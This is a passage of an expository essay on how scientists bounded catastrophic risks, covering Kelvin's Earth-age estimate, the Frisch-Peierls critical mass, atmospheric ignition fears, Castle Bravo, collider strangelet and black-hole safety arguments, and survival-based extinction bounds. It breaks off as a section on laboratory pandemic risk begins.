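| Kelvin's model with his central gradient | 100 million years |
| Kelvin's model with half of that gradient due to radioactivity in the crust | 400 million years |
| Kelvin's model with the lowest gradient he quoted | 480 million years |
| Perry's model with a solid lid of 50 kilometres | up to 2 or 3 billion years |
| Modern value | 4.5 billion years |

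The planetary scientist David Stevenson agreed. In a letter to Physics Today, *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists* (2010), he wrote that Kelvin's primary error was to neglect ways other than conduction for heat to leave the Earth. Perry's correction still leaves a gap of about a factor of two. Radioactive heat from the deep mantle can help close it, but only because convection brings that heat up.

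Like Perry, the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin questioned the model, showing at the end of the century that the Earth need not have started out molten. Both men attacked assumptions to which Kelvin had assigned no uncertainty. Kelvin's range of 24 million to 400 million years covered what he did not know about rocks, but it assumed he was right about how the planet cools.

### Frisch and Peierls on the critical mass of uranium

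By 1939 physicists knew that uranium nuclei can split and release energy in a chain reaction, but not how much uranium a bomb would need. That August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that such a bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, but might be too heavy for an aircraft. The load an aircraft could carry was therefore a natural threshold for the bomb's weight.

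In early 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, estimated the critical mass of pure uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. The critical mass is the smallest amount in which a chain reaction can sustain itself. They calculated about 600 grams. The modern value is about 46 kilograms (Reed 2025, *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*), so their estimate was too low by a factor of about 77.

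Mass grows with the cube of radius, so a radius about four times too small produced most of the error. The same radius is multiplied three times, so its error compounds instead of cancelling. A fourfold error would look tolerable in a length, but it changes the mass by a factor of 64 (4 × 4 × 4), or nearly two orders of magnitude.

*Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) traces the small radius to two assumptions that were wrong even by what physicists knew in 1940. The 600-gram estimate was therefore never an upper bound, and the error favoured Frisch and Peierls's conclusion that a bomb was feasible.

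That conclusion survived because the margin was wide. A typical bomb of the Second World War weighed 500 pounds, or 227 kilograms, including its casing. The estimate of 600 grams was nearly 400 times lighter, and the true figure of 46 kilograms is still only a fifth of the weight. But the uranium is only part of the weapon. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima weighed more than four tonnes, about twenty times as much as a typical bomb, and a heavy bomber could still carry it. Whether an aircraft could carry the weapon depended on its total weight and the aircraft's maximum load, so an estimate of the uranium alone could not settle the question.

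Frisch and Peierls estimated that the explosion would equal 1,000 tons of dynamite, but the first test released about twenty times as much energy. Although both of their main numbers were wrong by more than an order of magnitude, they correctly concluded that one aircraft could carry a weapon able to destroy the centre of a big city.

The same estimate would have been a poor guide to the cost of a bomb. Separating uranium-235 from ordinary uranium is slow and expensive, and a bomb needed far more of it than the memorandum implied. The Manhattan Project cost about 2 billion dollars and employed more than 125,000 people. In Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (2024), the astrophysicist Michael Wiescher says its biggest expense was the plants that made the fuel. A government that had approved the project in 1940 because it expected to need only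 600 grams of uranium-235 would have relied on a badly wrong number.

No government did that. The memorandum reached Henry Tizard, who headed the British committee on the science of air warfare, and he had a new committee investigate. Reed notes that the new committee's report, in the summer of 1941, strongly influenced the American programme. Frisch and Peierls also warned that German scientists might already be working on a bomb. Showing that the bomb might be practicable was enough to decide whether to investigate further, and a false alarm would have wasted only a few physicists' time.

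### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists discussing atomic bomb design at Berkeley whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the surrounding air fuse, and the heat they released might make more nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalled the episode in a 1991 interview that the journalist John Horgan published as *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe did the calculation and found ignition "just incredibly unlikely".

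His calculation rested on theory. Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). The best-known written argument, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, came only in August 1946, a year after the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" compares the rate at which fusion adds energy to hot air with the rate at which radiation removes it. Electrons in the hot gas emit X-rays, which carry energy away because the surrounding air is transparent to them. If losses exceed gains at every temperature, the reaction dies out however hot the air is at the start.

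Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had poor data, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They calculated the chance of fusion from the full size of the nitrogen nucleus, as if nuclei that collided with enough energy always fused. Nitrogen nuclei can react in several ways, and they assumed every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, the yield of the most energetic one they thought would be common. They also assumed that all of this energy stayed in the air where the reaction happened. They meant the result as an upper bound on the energy gained, to compare with the energy lost by radiation.

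They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". It falls as the air gets hotter, a decline they called "disquieting". In *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, Wiescher quotes their figure for its lowest value, about 1.6 at just above 10 million electronvolts (more than 100 billion degrees).

A margin of 1.6 would be worthless for an ordinary estimate with inputs this rough, but it is enough for a genuine bound. The most doubtful input was the chance of fusion, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure it. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the experiments showed that fusion was less likely than the 1946 report had assumed, so the upper bound held.

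The argument had another, far wider margin in temperature. A bomb heats the air to a few million degrees, while the ratio falls to 1.6 at a temperature tens of thousands of times higher. At a few million degrees, nitrogen nuclei rarely have enough energy to overcome their electrical repulsion, so they hardly fuse at all.

Heating a little air to 100 billion degrees would not be enough either, because the fragments from each fusion would fly out of a small volume and take their energy with them. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller put the necessary radius at 57 metres. Heating that much air would take about a million times the energy of the Trinity bomb, even if all the energy went into the air, and they thought that a fission bomb could deliver at most about 1 percent of its energy to the air. Even with a large enough bomb, the hot electrons would lose still more energy in collisions with light,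 which would raise the safety factor further.

Bethe had an argument that did not depend on any of these rates. In an article that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists put online in 2020, he observes that the centres of ordinary stars, at about 20 million degrees, are much hotter than the air around an atomic bomb. Nuclear reactions must therefore be less frequent in that air than in stars, which take millions or billions of years to use up their fuel.

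In their 1946 report, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, and even less reasonable to expect it to spread without limit. But they left open a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some less simple way than they had analysed. They also wrote that the shock and radioactive contamination from a fire confined to a few hundred metres might be catastrophic worldwide. They called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

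Later evidence removed most of these doubts. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, 2,500 times as powerful as Trinity, and the air did not ignite. Even that bomb released only about a four-hundredth of the energy needed to heat a 57-metre sphere of air to the temperature in the report. After a public controversy in the 1970s, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory re-examined the question. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts that the laboratory's director reported that neither the air nor the sea could sustain such a reaction, even with unrealistically powerful bombs. Livermore physicists later calculated that igniting an ocean would take twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the Earth's oceans contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

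Physicists still disagree about how certain anyone could have been before the first test that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain, and that at Trinity he worried only that the bomb would fail to go off. Wiescher says in Advanced Science News that people in the early test programme "just did not know how reliable their models and assumptions were", although the models turned out to be pretty good. Teller took a similar view in October 1945, when he wrote to Enrico Fermi that the first test had carried more risk than a hydrogen bomb would, because it had required physicists to extrapolate further from known facts.

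### Compton's figure of three in a million

Many accounts say that the Manhattan Project calculated the chance of destroying the world and went ahead because it was just under three in a million. The figure comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in American Weekly in 1959, after talking to Compton. In the passage that Inside Science reprints, Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chances had been more than about three in a million, and that calculation "proved the figures slightly less".

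No known calculation produced such a number. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examined the 1946 report and found no estimate of the probability of catastrophe, nor any result from which to derive one. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had compared the rates of energy gain and loss. A safety factor of 1.6 means that losses exceed gains by 60 percent if the assumptions hold, but it does not measure how likely the assumptions are to be wrong.

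Bethe rejected the figure too, but he gave different explanations of where it came from. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that ignition was impossible rather than improbable. In 1991 he told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations. When Kent asked him about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large".

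Kent thinks that Compton probably did say something of the kind. If Buck had got it wrong, Compton could easily have corrected her, and he had good reason to, since the story made him look as if he had gambled with the future of humanity. As far as Kent knows, he never did correct her. If the account is right, three in a million was the threshold of risk that Compton found tolerable in wartime, and the estimate that supposedly fell just below it has no known source.

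If the story had been true, the decision would have been reckless even by its own standard. An estimate "slightly less" than the threshold is below it by a factor of barely more than 1. Given the tenfold errors that Mosleh and Feldman found in expert estimates of very small probabilities, nobody could know that a risk was two in a million rather than twenty. The figure also varies between retellings. The addendum to the interview with Bethe gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

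The physicists had good reason to think that ignition was impossible if their theory was right. They did not quantify the chance that the theory or the calculation was wrong.

### Castle Bravo

Bomb designers did make a serious error of that kind eight years later. On 1 March 1954 the United States conducted the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, and between 4 and 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, nearly double the top of that range. They had treated part of the fuel as inert, leaving out a reaction through which it added to the explosion.

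Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands to the east, partly because of the wind. It also fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the area the United States had declared dangerous, and one of the men died later that year. The yield was 2.5 times the central estimate, a small error in orders of magnitude. The range of 4 to 8 megatons allowed for uncertainty in the reactions the designers had included, as Kelvin's range had allowed for uncertainty about rocks.

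Wiescher and Langanke say the 1946 report on the atmosphere also left out a reaction, in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. The reaction releases little energy and did not make ignition more likely.

An omission that raised the energy gains by a factor of 2.5, as Castle Bravo's raised its yield, would have cut the ratio of losses to gains at 100 billion degrees from 1.6 to 0.64, so burning air would have gained more energy than it lost. The atmosphere would still have been safe, because no bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. To ignite it, a missing reaction would have had to run fast at only a few million degrees. Bethe's comparison with the stars is good evidence against such a reaction, since stars contain hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen at higher temperatures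 and burn slowly.

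## Upper bounds on catastrophe drawn from survival: colliders and natural extinction

Bethe's comparison with the stars was reassuring because a hotter version of the experiment had already happened in nature. In 1999 physicists used the same kind of comparison to quantify the risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island that would smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. That July the physicist Frank Wilczek had written in Scientific American about strangelets, hypothetical particles that such collisions might produce, and compared them to a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but questions about the collider's safety multiplied in the media, as *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts.

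Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three possible disasters. A collision might create a black hole that swallows the Earth. It might trigger vacuum decay, a change of empty space to a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Or it might make a dangerous strangelet.

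Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down, and a strangelet would contain strange quarks as well. If it had a negative charge, it would attract nearby nuclei, absorb them and grow, possibly until it had converted the whole Earth. A positive strangelet would repel nuclei and do no harm. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small pieces to last long enough to start growing, the collider to be able to make one, and its charge to be negative. Busza and colleagues considered each condition unlikely and thought that theory alone excluded the danger. But nobody could calculate the properties of strange matter reliably, so they also looked for evidence in nature.

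### The cosmic ray argument

Cosmic rays are particles, some of them heavy nuclei, that cross space at enormous speeds. The Moon has no atmosphere to stop them and plenty of iron in its soil, so heavy nuclei have been hitting heavy nuclei there for about 5 billion years. Let N be the number of such collisions so far, and p the chance that a single one creates a dangerous strangelet. The expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon is then Np, and one would have been enough to destroy it. Since the Moon is still there, Np is unlikely to be much above 1, so p is at most about 1/N. If a collider makes n collisions, and each is no more dangerous than those on the Moon, the risk it poses is at most about

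n / N

Busza and colleagues estimated that iron nuclei have hit iron on the Moon 10²⁸ times, and that RHIC would produce 2 × 10¹¹ gold-gold collisions in ten years. The ratio of RHIC collisions to lunar ones is 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, or one to 50 million billion.

The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees first applied the argument to vacuum decay in 1983. They counted all the collisions in space whose effects could have reached us by now. With updated data, Busza and colleagues estimated that there had been 10⁴⁷ energetic collisions between iron nuclei, and derived an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻²⁶ on the risk that RHIC's gold collisions would trigger vacuum decay.

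CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, later relied on the same reasoning for its more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started up in 2008. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) estimates that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's energy have struck the Earth, compared with about 10¹⁷ collisions expected in each of the two main detectors. The Sun's surface area is 10,000 times larger than the Earth's, so the Sun has been through the equivalent of the whole LHC programme about a billion times.

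### How the bounds moved with the assumptions

A cosmic ray hits a stationary Moon, so whatever the collision produces flies onwards at close to the speed of light. A strangelet moving that fast would probably break up in the lunar soil before it came to rest. In RHIC, two beams of equal energy meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. A collision in RHIC might therefore be far more dangerous than the same collision on the Moon.

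In a revised version of their report, Busza and colleagues allowed for this by counting only one in a million of the strangelets made on the Moon. They then calculated four bounds, each with a different assumption about which lunar collisions were comparable to RHIC's.

*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) avoided the problem of speed by considering cosmic rays that hit one another in space. Some meet almost head-on with almost equal energies, as the beams do in RHIC. A slow strangelet from such a collision would drift with the surrounding gas until it became part of a new star. It would then consume the star in an explosion resembling a supernova.

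Dar and colleagues calculated that if one RHIC collision has probability p of making a slow strangelet, a typical star would contain about 10¹⁶p of them. A galaxy of 25 billion stars, each formed from gas that had collected strangelets for 10 billion years, would then lose 2.5 × 10¹⁶p stars a year. Such a galaxy has about five supernovae in a thousand years, and Dar and colleagues reasoned that astronomers would have noticed a new type that raised this rate by half, so p is below 10⁻¹⁹. At 20 billion collisions a year, the risk over ten years is below 2 × 10⁻⁸. The bound is a hundred times weaker if strangelets consume stars and planets very slowly.

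| Evidence | Collisions that count as similar to RHIC's | Upper bound on the risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon | Iron on iron, at the energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| The Moon | Very heavy nuclei on iron, at those lower energies | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The Moon | Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ |
| The Moon | Very heavy nuclei on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 (no bound) |
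| Supernovae | Very heavy nuclei on each other, at RHIC's energy, fast destruction | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Supernovae | The same, slow destruction | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

The result depends much more on which collisions are judged relevant than on how many occurred. Busza and colleagues had physical reasons to think that iron was nearly as good as gold at making strangelets and that lower energies were more favourable, so they took the first row "very seriously". The same two assumptions would tighten the supernova bound by more than fourteen orders of magnitude. Someone who rejects both assumptions can't use the Moon's survival to bound the risk.

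Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, looked for ways the bounds could fail. A strangelet that lasted a second would have time to start growing in the walls of the collider, but in space it would decay long before it reached a star. The supernova argument would then fail, though the lunar one would not. Kent's general objection was that no bound follows from data alone. He noted that in ordinary research scientists rightly ignore an idea with a 1 percent chance of being true, but anyone who wants to show that a risk is below one in 50 million has to be about that sure of every assumption the argument depends on. Neither group had tried to show that its assumptions were that certain.

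Busza and colleagues later accepted much of this. In their revised report, they concede that under worst-case assumptions there is "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the risk. They still considered RHIC safe, because the worst cases required very contrived physics and theory gave separate reasons to doubt that dangerous strangelets exist.

### How small the risk had to be

Neither group had said at the outset what level of risk would be acceptable. In his later critique of global risk assessments, Kent multiplied their bounds by the world's population, then about 6 billion. A bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ allows up to 120 expected deaths, and a bound of 10⁻⁵ allows up to 60,000. He argued that RHIC would never have been approved if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Álvaro de Rújula, who co-wrote the supernova argument, told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound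 by the population. But comparing expected losses is standard in risk analysis, and risk-averse people would treat a small chance of killing everyone as worse than the certain loss of 120 lives.

The physicists had also misread their own numbers. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At the bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, the expected number of disasters over that time would be one, and the chance of at least one would be 63 percent. Busza and colleagues made a similar mistake in the first version of their report. They called p = 10⁻¹⁹ "a factor of 10⁸ below the value required for the safety of RHIC", but they were comparing it with the value at which RHIC would be expected to make one dangerous strangelet. They also described lunar bounds of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

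In effect, they had ruled out a near-certain disaster by a wide margin, but the decision threshold was a far lower probability. After Kent's criticism, Busza and colleagues withdrew the reassuring descriptions and stated that they did not attempt to decide what risk was acceptable. According to Kent, Brookhaven did not seek new authorisation based on the revised report, and in 2003 its website still directed readers to the original.

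Kent suggested several thresholds. An expected toll below one death requires a risk well under 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. British rules for nuclear waste aimed for a risk of at most one in a million a year to a group that might contain only a few people. Scaling that up to the whole population implies a risk of less than 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting future generations lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year, assuming humanity could last another billion years. Only the most favourable bound in the table falls below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, by a factor of 8, and none comes near the other two limits.

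Even these comparisons slightly overstate the strength of the bounds. Each corresponds to one expected strangelet on the Moon (or, for the supernovae, to a rate that astronomers would just notice). If the expected number was one, the Moon still had a 37 percent chance of surviving, so its survival is only weak evidence against that value. Survival excludes an expected number with 95 percent confidence only if that number is about three or more, which makes the lunar bounds about three times weaker.

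The true risk from RHIC may well be zero, and Kent thought it was if current theory is right. But he argued that a decision-maker who relies only on an upper bound should be willing to go ahead even if the risk were equal to that bound.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned the worry about hidden assumptions into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that a safety argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen in two ways, either with the argument sound or with it flawed. The first has probability P(X|A)P(A), where P(X|A) is the probability of X given A, and the second has probability P(X|not A)P(not A). Since the two exclude each other, their probabilities add:

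P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X|A). Suppose it puts the risk at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues imagine a reader who gives the argument a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The risk is now about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report's argument is flawed. A more precise version of the original calculation would hardly change the total, which would still be about one in a million even if the report had concluded that the catastrophe was impossible.

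A failure rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They describe three ways an argument can fail: the underlying theory may be inadequate, the model may leave something out (as at Castle Bravo), or the calculation may contain a mistake. The supernova argument took around 30 steps. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed.

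Mistakes turn up throughout this dispute. The first RHIC report stated that the collider would produce "almost eighteen orders of magnitude fewer" collisions than the Moon had experienced, but its two figures differ by less than seventeen orders of magnitude. Kent discovered in 2015 that he had doubled the weakest of the lunar bounds when copying it. Ord and colleagues wrongly attribute Kelvin's error about the age of the Earth to his ignorance of radioactivity.

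None of the three mistakes changed the main conclusions. The second term is P(not A) multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw, and a flawed argument for safety does not make that chance high. Ord and colleagues write that the 0.3 percent would "easily overshadow" the supernova estimate, but at 0.3 percent the second term exceeds the yearly bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ only if the chance of disaster given a flaw is above about 7 in 10 million. Even if the astronomy were wrong, a disaster would still require strange matter to meet the four conditions.

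Nobody has a good way of estimating P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, as "Probing the Improbable" acknowledges. Its illustrative LHC calculation assumes that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety case has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The collider would then be acceptable only if P(X|not A) were below 0.15 percent, and the paper calls it overly bold to assume so without a substantial argument. This is close to the argument from ignorance. Modest theoretical claims can be enough to get below the limit. For strangelets, four conditions that each have a one in ten chance, given the ones before, yield 0.01 percent. The formula remains useful because it identifies P(X|not A) as the number that needs defending, though it does not provide a lower bound for it.

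### Doubt works in both directions

Doubt about an argument can raise or lower a risk estimate. P(X) is a weighted average of P(X|A) and P(X|not A), so doubt pulls the estimate away from the argument's answer and towards what one would believe without the argument. Doubt raises an estimate of one in a billion, because almost any other figure is higher, and lowers an estimate close to certainty. For example, suppose an argument gives a disaster a 99.9 percent probability but has a 10 percent chance of being flawed, in which case the odds are even. The probability of disaster is then about 95 percent. For answers in the middle, a small chance that the argument is flawed makes little difference, as in Ord and colleagues' example of a risk that rises from 10 to 10.001 percent.

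Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid every action, even though any argument for safety could be flawed and billions of lives are at stake. Nobody can prove, for example, that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. But when nobody can name a plausible mechanism, they argue, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world as dropping it, so the two risks cancel out.

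This works for pencils but is less clear for colliders. Strangelets are a specific, though very speculative, mechanism that gives a reason to think running the machine is riskier than leaving it off. On the other side, Kent considered the possibility that basic physics might one day lead to a discovery that saves a great many lives, with a probability that need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. Anyone who takes tiny chances of disaster seriously has to do the same for tiny chances of rescue. But that is a case for accepting a risk because of its benefits, and nobody had made it for RHIC.

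Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to themselves. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that the report's figure of one in a billion should be taken at face value. The remaining 10 percent chance that the right figure is one in a million still raises the estimate to about one in 10 million. They do not claim that tiny probabilities are always unreliable, since lottery operators routinely calculate them correctly.

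### Several arguments for one conclusion

The risk from argument failure shrinks if a second argument leads to the same conclusion and would hold even if the first were wrong. The safety case for black holes at the LHC developed this way, though partly because earlier versions had been called into question. In 1999 physicists gave assurances that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two groups of theorists showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes what followed. A 2003 CERN report concluded that any such black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, an effect that nobody had observed. The next year a pioneer of black-hole evaporation theory questioned whether the effect was real, and CERN commissioned new work.

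The result was a paper by Giddings and Mangano (2008), *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. Ord and colleagues regard it as a good example of how to bound a risk, because it has three layers:

1. Several different physical theories imply that small black holes decay quickly.
2. If they did not decay, they would probably keep the electric charge with which they form. Cosmic rays would then have made charged black holes too, and matter slows charged objects down, so these would have stopped inside the Earth and other bodies that are still intact.
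3. If black holes were both stable and neutral, those from cosmic rays might pass straight through the Earth while slower ones from the LHC stayed. Either they would need longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it, or they would grow so fast that dense stars (white dwarfs and neutron stars), which can stop even neutral black holes, would have died long before the ages at which astronomers observe them.

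If each layer had a one in a hundred chance of failing and the failures were independent, all three would fail together one time in a million. Independence is doubtful, though, because a mistaken idea about gravity in extra dimensions could undermine more than one layer, and the same two people wrote all three. Stacking the layers still helps as long as the next one might hold when one fails.

The paper concludes that there is "no risk of any significance whatsoever" but gives no probability of disaster. Johnson argues that CERN had learned from RHIC to avoid numbers, since people are likely to multiply any stated bound by the world's population. In a talk, Mangano gave a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, but it was the chance that a certain white dwarf would have survived if the LHC could make dangerous black holes. That figure depends on the model of how black holes consume stars, and the chance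 that the model is wrong is many orders of magnitude larger.

### An upper bound on natural extinction

The survival of our own species provides a bound of the same kind. If natural causes have a constant probability μ of wiping out humanity in any year, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − μ)ᵀ, which is close to e^(−μT) when μ is small. A high μ would make a long record of survival very unlikely. To exclude every rate at which the chance of surviving would have been below some level ε, set e^(−μT) equal to ε and solve for μ:

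μ = ln(1/ε) / T

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. With ε at 10 percent, the formula gives 2.3/200,000, or about one in 87,000 a year. If the yearly risk of extinction were one in 14,000, the chance of surviving this long would be less than one in a million. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) therefore concludes that the yearly risk is almost guaranteed to be below one in 14,000 and likely to be below one in 87,000. Using the record of the whole genus *Homo*, about ten times as long, lowers the one in 87,000 figure to one in 870,000.

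An upper bound of one in 87,000 a year comes to roughly 0.1 percent over a century. The actual risk may be far lower. Kent cites an estimate that asteroids 10 kilometres across strike the Earth about once in 100 million years, a rate less than a thousandth of the bound.

The argument uses only one measured input, the age of the species, which need not be precise. The age enters the calculation only once, so an error of 50 percent in it changes the bound by about the same proportion. The figure of 200,000 years is a lower bound on the age, and a longer history would only tighten the result. The calculation also covers every natural danger, including those that would be missed by adding up the risks from known dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

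The argument from survival assumes a constant rate of catastrophe. If a risk built up over time, long survival would be weaker evidence about the present rate. The step from "survival would have been unlikely at this rate" to "the rate is probably lower" also assumes that nobody already had strong reasons to expect a high rate.

### Only survivors can look back

A more troubling objection is that nobody could have observed anything other than survival. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, imagine that vacuum decay sterilises the average neighbourhood in the universe every 10,000 years. Anyone able to think about the question would still live on a planet that had escaped so far, so they conclude that the Earth's long survival does not rule out even a rate this high. This selection effect threatens any bound whose evidence is the observer's own survival.

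Observer selection most weakens the smallest of the RHIC bounds, the figure of 2 × 10⁻²⁶ for vacuum decay. That figure rested on the absence of any such event in the part of the universe that could have affected us, but if one had occurred, nobody would have been left to notice. Ord and colleagues point out that RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom identified this gap in its safety report.

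The strangelet and black-hole bounds are better supported because they also rest on the survival of other objects. Tegmark and Bostrom note that every planet from Mercury to Neptune is intact, that planets around other stars still cast shadows of the expected size, and that many stars are more than 10 billion years old. People on Earth could have seen some of these objects destroyed and survived, unless the destruction also released particles that destroyed the Earth.

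No one could observe vacuum decay and survive, because the destruction would arrive at the same moment as the light from it. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore based their bound on when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang and later than many other habitable planets. If such catastrophes were frequent, few regions of space would last long enough to produce a late planet, and most observers would live on early ones. They used the estimated ages of habitable planets to calculate, with 99.9 percent confidence, that these catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years in any one place. They combined this with the RHIC report's figure that nature triggers such events at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would, and got a bound of 10⁻¹² a year for accelerators.

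In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent objected to both steps. If catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate once they have formed, a planet that forms late is as likely as one that forms early to survive long enough for observers to evolve. We therefore can't infer the rate from when the Earth formed. The argument works only if a catastrophe can also prevent a planet from ever forming. Asteroids, supernovae and strangelets can't do that, but vacuum decay plausibly could, because it would ruin a region for good. So the first step seems to hold for vacuum decay, the only one of these disasters that needed it.

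Kent's objection to the second step is harder to answer. He wrote that under the RHIC report's most cautious assumptions, nature's rate is only 10 times that of accelerators, not 1,000 times. That would raise the bound from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁰ a year. Keeping the lower figure would require showing that the cautious assumptions have much less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right, and nobody had shown this.

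The same issue arises for human extinction. The term "anthropic shadow" refers to the part of the past in which certain catastrophes cannot appear, because they would have prevented the observers from existing. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) argues that selection effects either erase or heavily skew what we can infer from past records about how catastrophes shaped life on Earth.

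But an observation can be evidence even if the observer could not have observed the alternative. Suppose a patient has one of two operations, chosen by a coin toss. One kills 90 percent of patients and the other kills 10 percent. A patient who wakes up should be 90 percent sure of having had the safer operation, even though no patient can observe their own death. By the same logic, humanity's existence today is evidence against high rates of extinction, and the original bound still holds.

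The comparison is imperfect because the patient existed before the operation and could wonder about the outcome, whereas no one alive today existed 200,000 years ago to wonder whether humans would survive. Whether this difference matters depends on whether people may treat their own existence as evidence or must take it for granted, and philosophers disagree about that. Even someone who takes it for granted can learn something from how long humans have survived. If extinction were very frequent, most of those who ever calculated their species' extinction rate would belong to young species, unless a species always takes about 200,000 years to make its first such calculation.

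Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think survivorship bias is unlikely to affect their bounds. They find the bounds consistent with extinction rates among mammals, the typical lifespans of other hominin species and the frequency of mass extinctions. This evidence is largely free of that bias, since most species could have died out without preventing humans from being here to study their fossils. It makes the natural extinction bound much more reliable than one based on human survival alone.

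The safe operation of RHIC and the LHC so far has no such support. Like the patient who wakes up, people can take it as some evidence that the machines are safe only if they may treat their own existence as evidence.

### Why the bound does not cover new technologies

The natural bound holds only for dangers that existed throughout the period of survival. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, notes that technology in the past century has made nuclear weapons possible and is likely to make even more devastating ones possible. For such dangers T is short, so the formula gives only a weak bound. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years, which with ε at 10 percent excludes only an extinction risk above about 3 percent a year. Ten years with a new technology exclude only risks above about 20 percent a year, and the formula gives no bound for a technology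 that nobody has built yet.

Tegmark and Bostrom likewise exclude disasters that only certain technologies make possible, such as nuclear annihilation and engineered microorganisms. Colliders are an exception among new machines because cosmic rays had been producing similar collisions for billions of years. Natural epidemics are much weaker evidence about engineered pathogens, since a laboratory can combine traits that may never have occurred together in nature.

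## Estimates of the risk that a laboratory starts a pandemic

People who estimate the danger from engineered pathogens usually start from laboratory accidents. The best-known dispute concerns flu. Virologists had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which they use as stand-ins for people. In 2014 the US government paused funding for new work like this on flu and two coronaviruses. Two estimates of the risk, published within six weeks of each other, differ by a factor of about 40 million.

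### Two estimates from the same accident records

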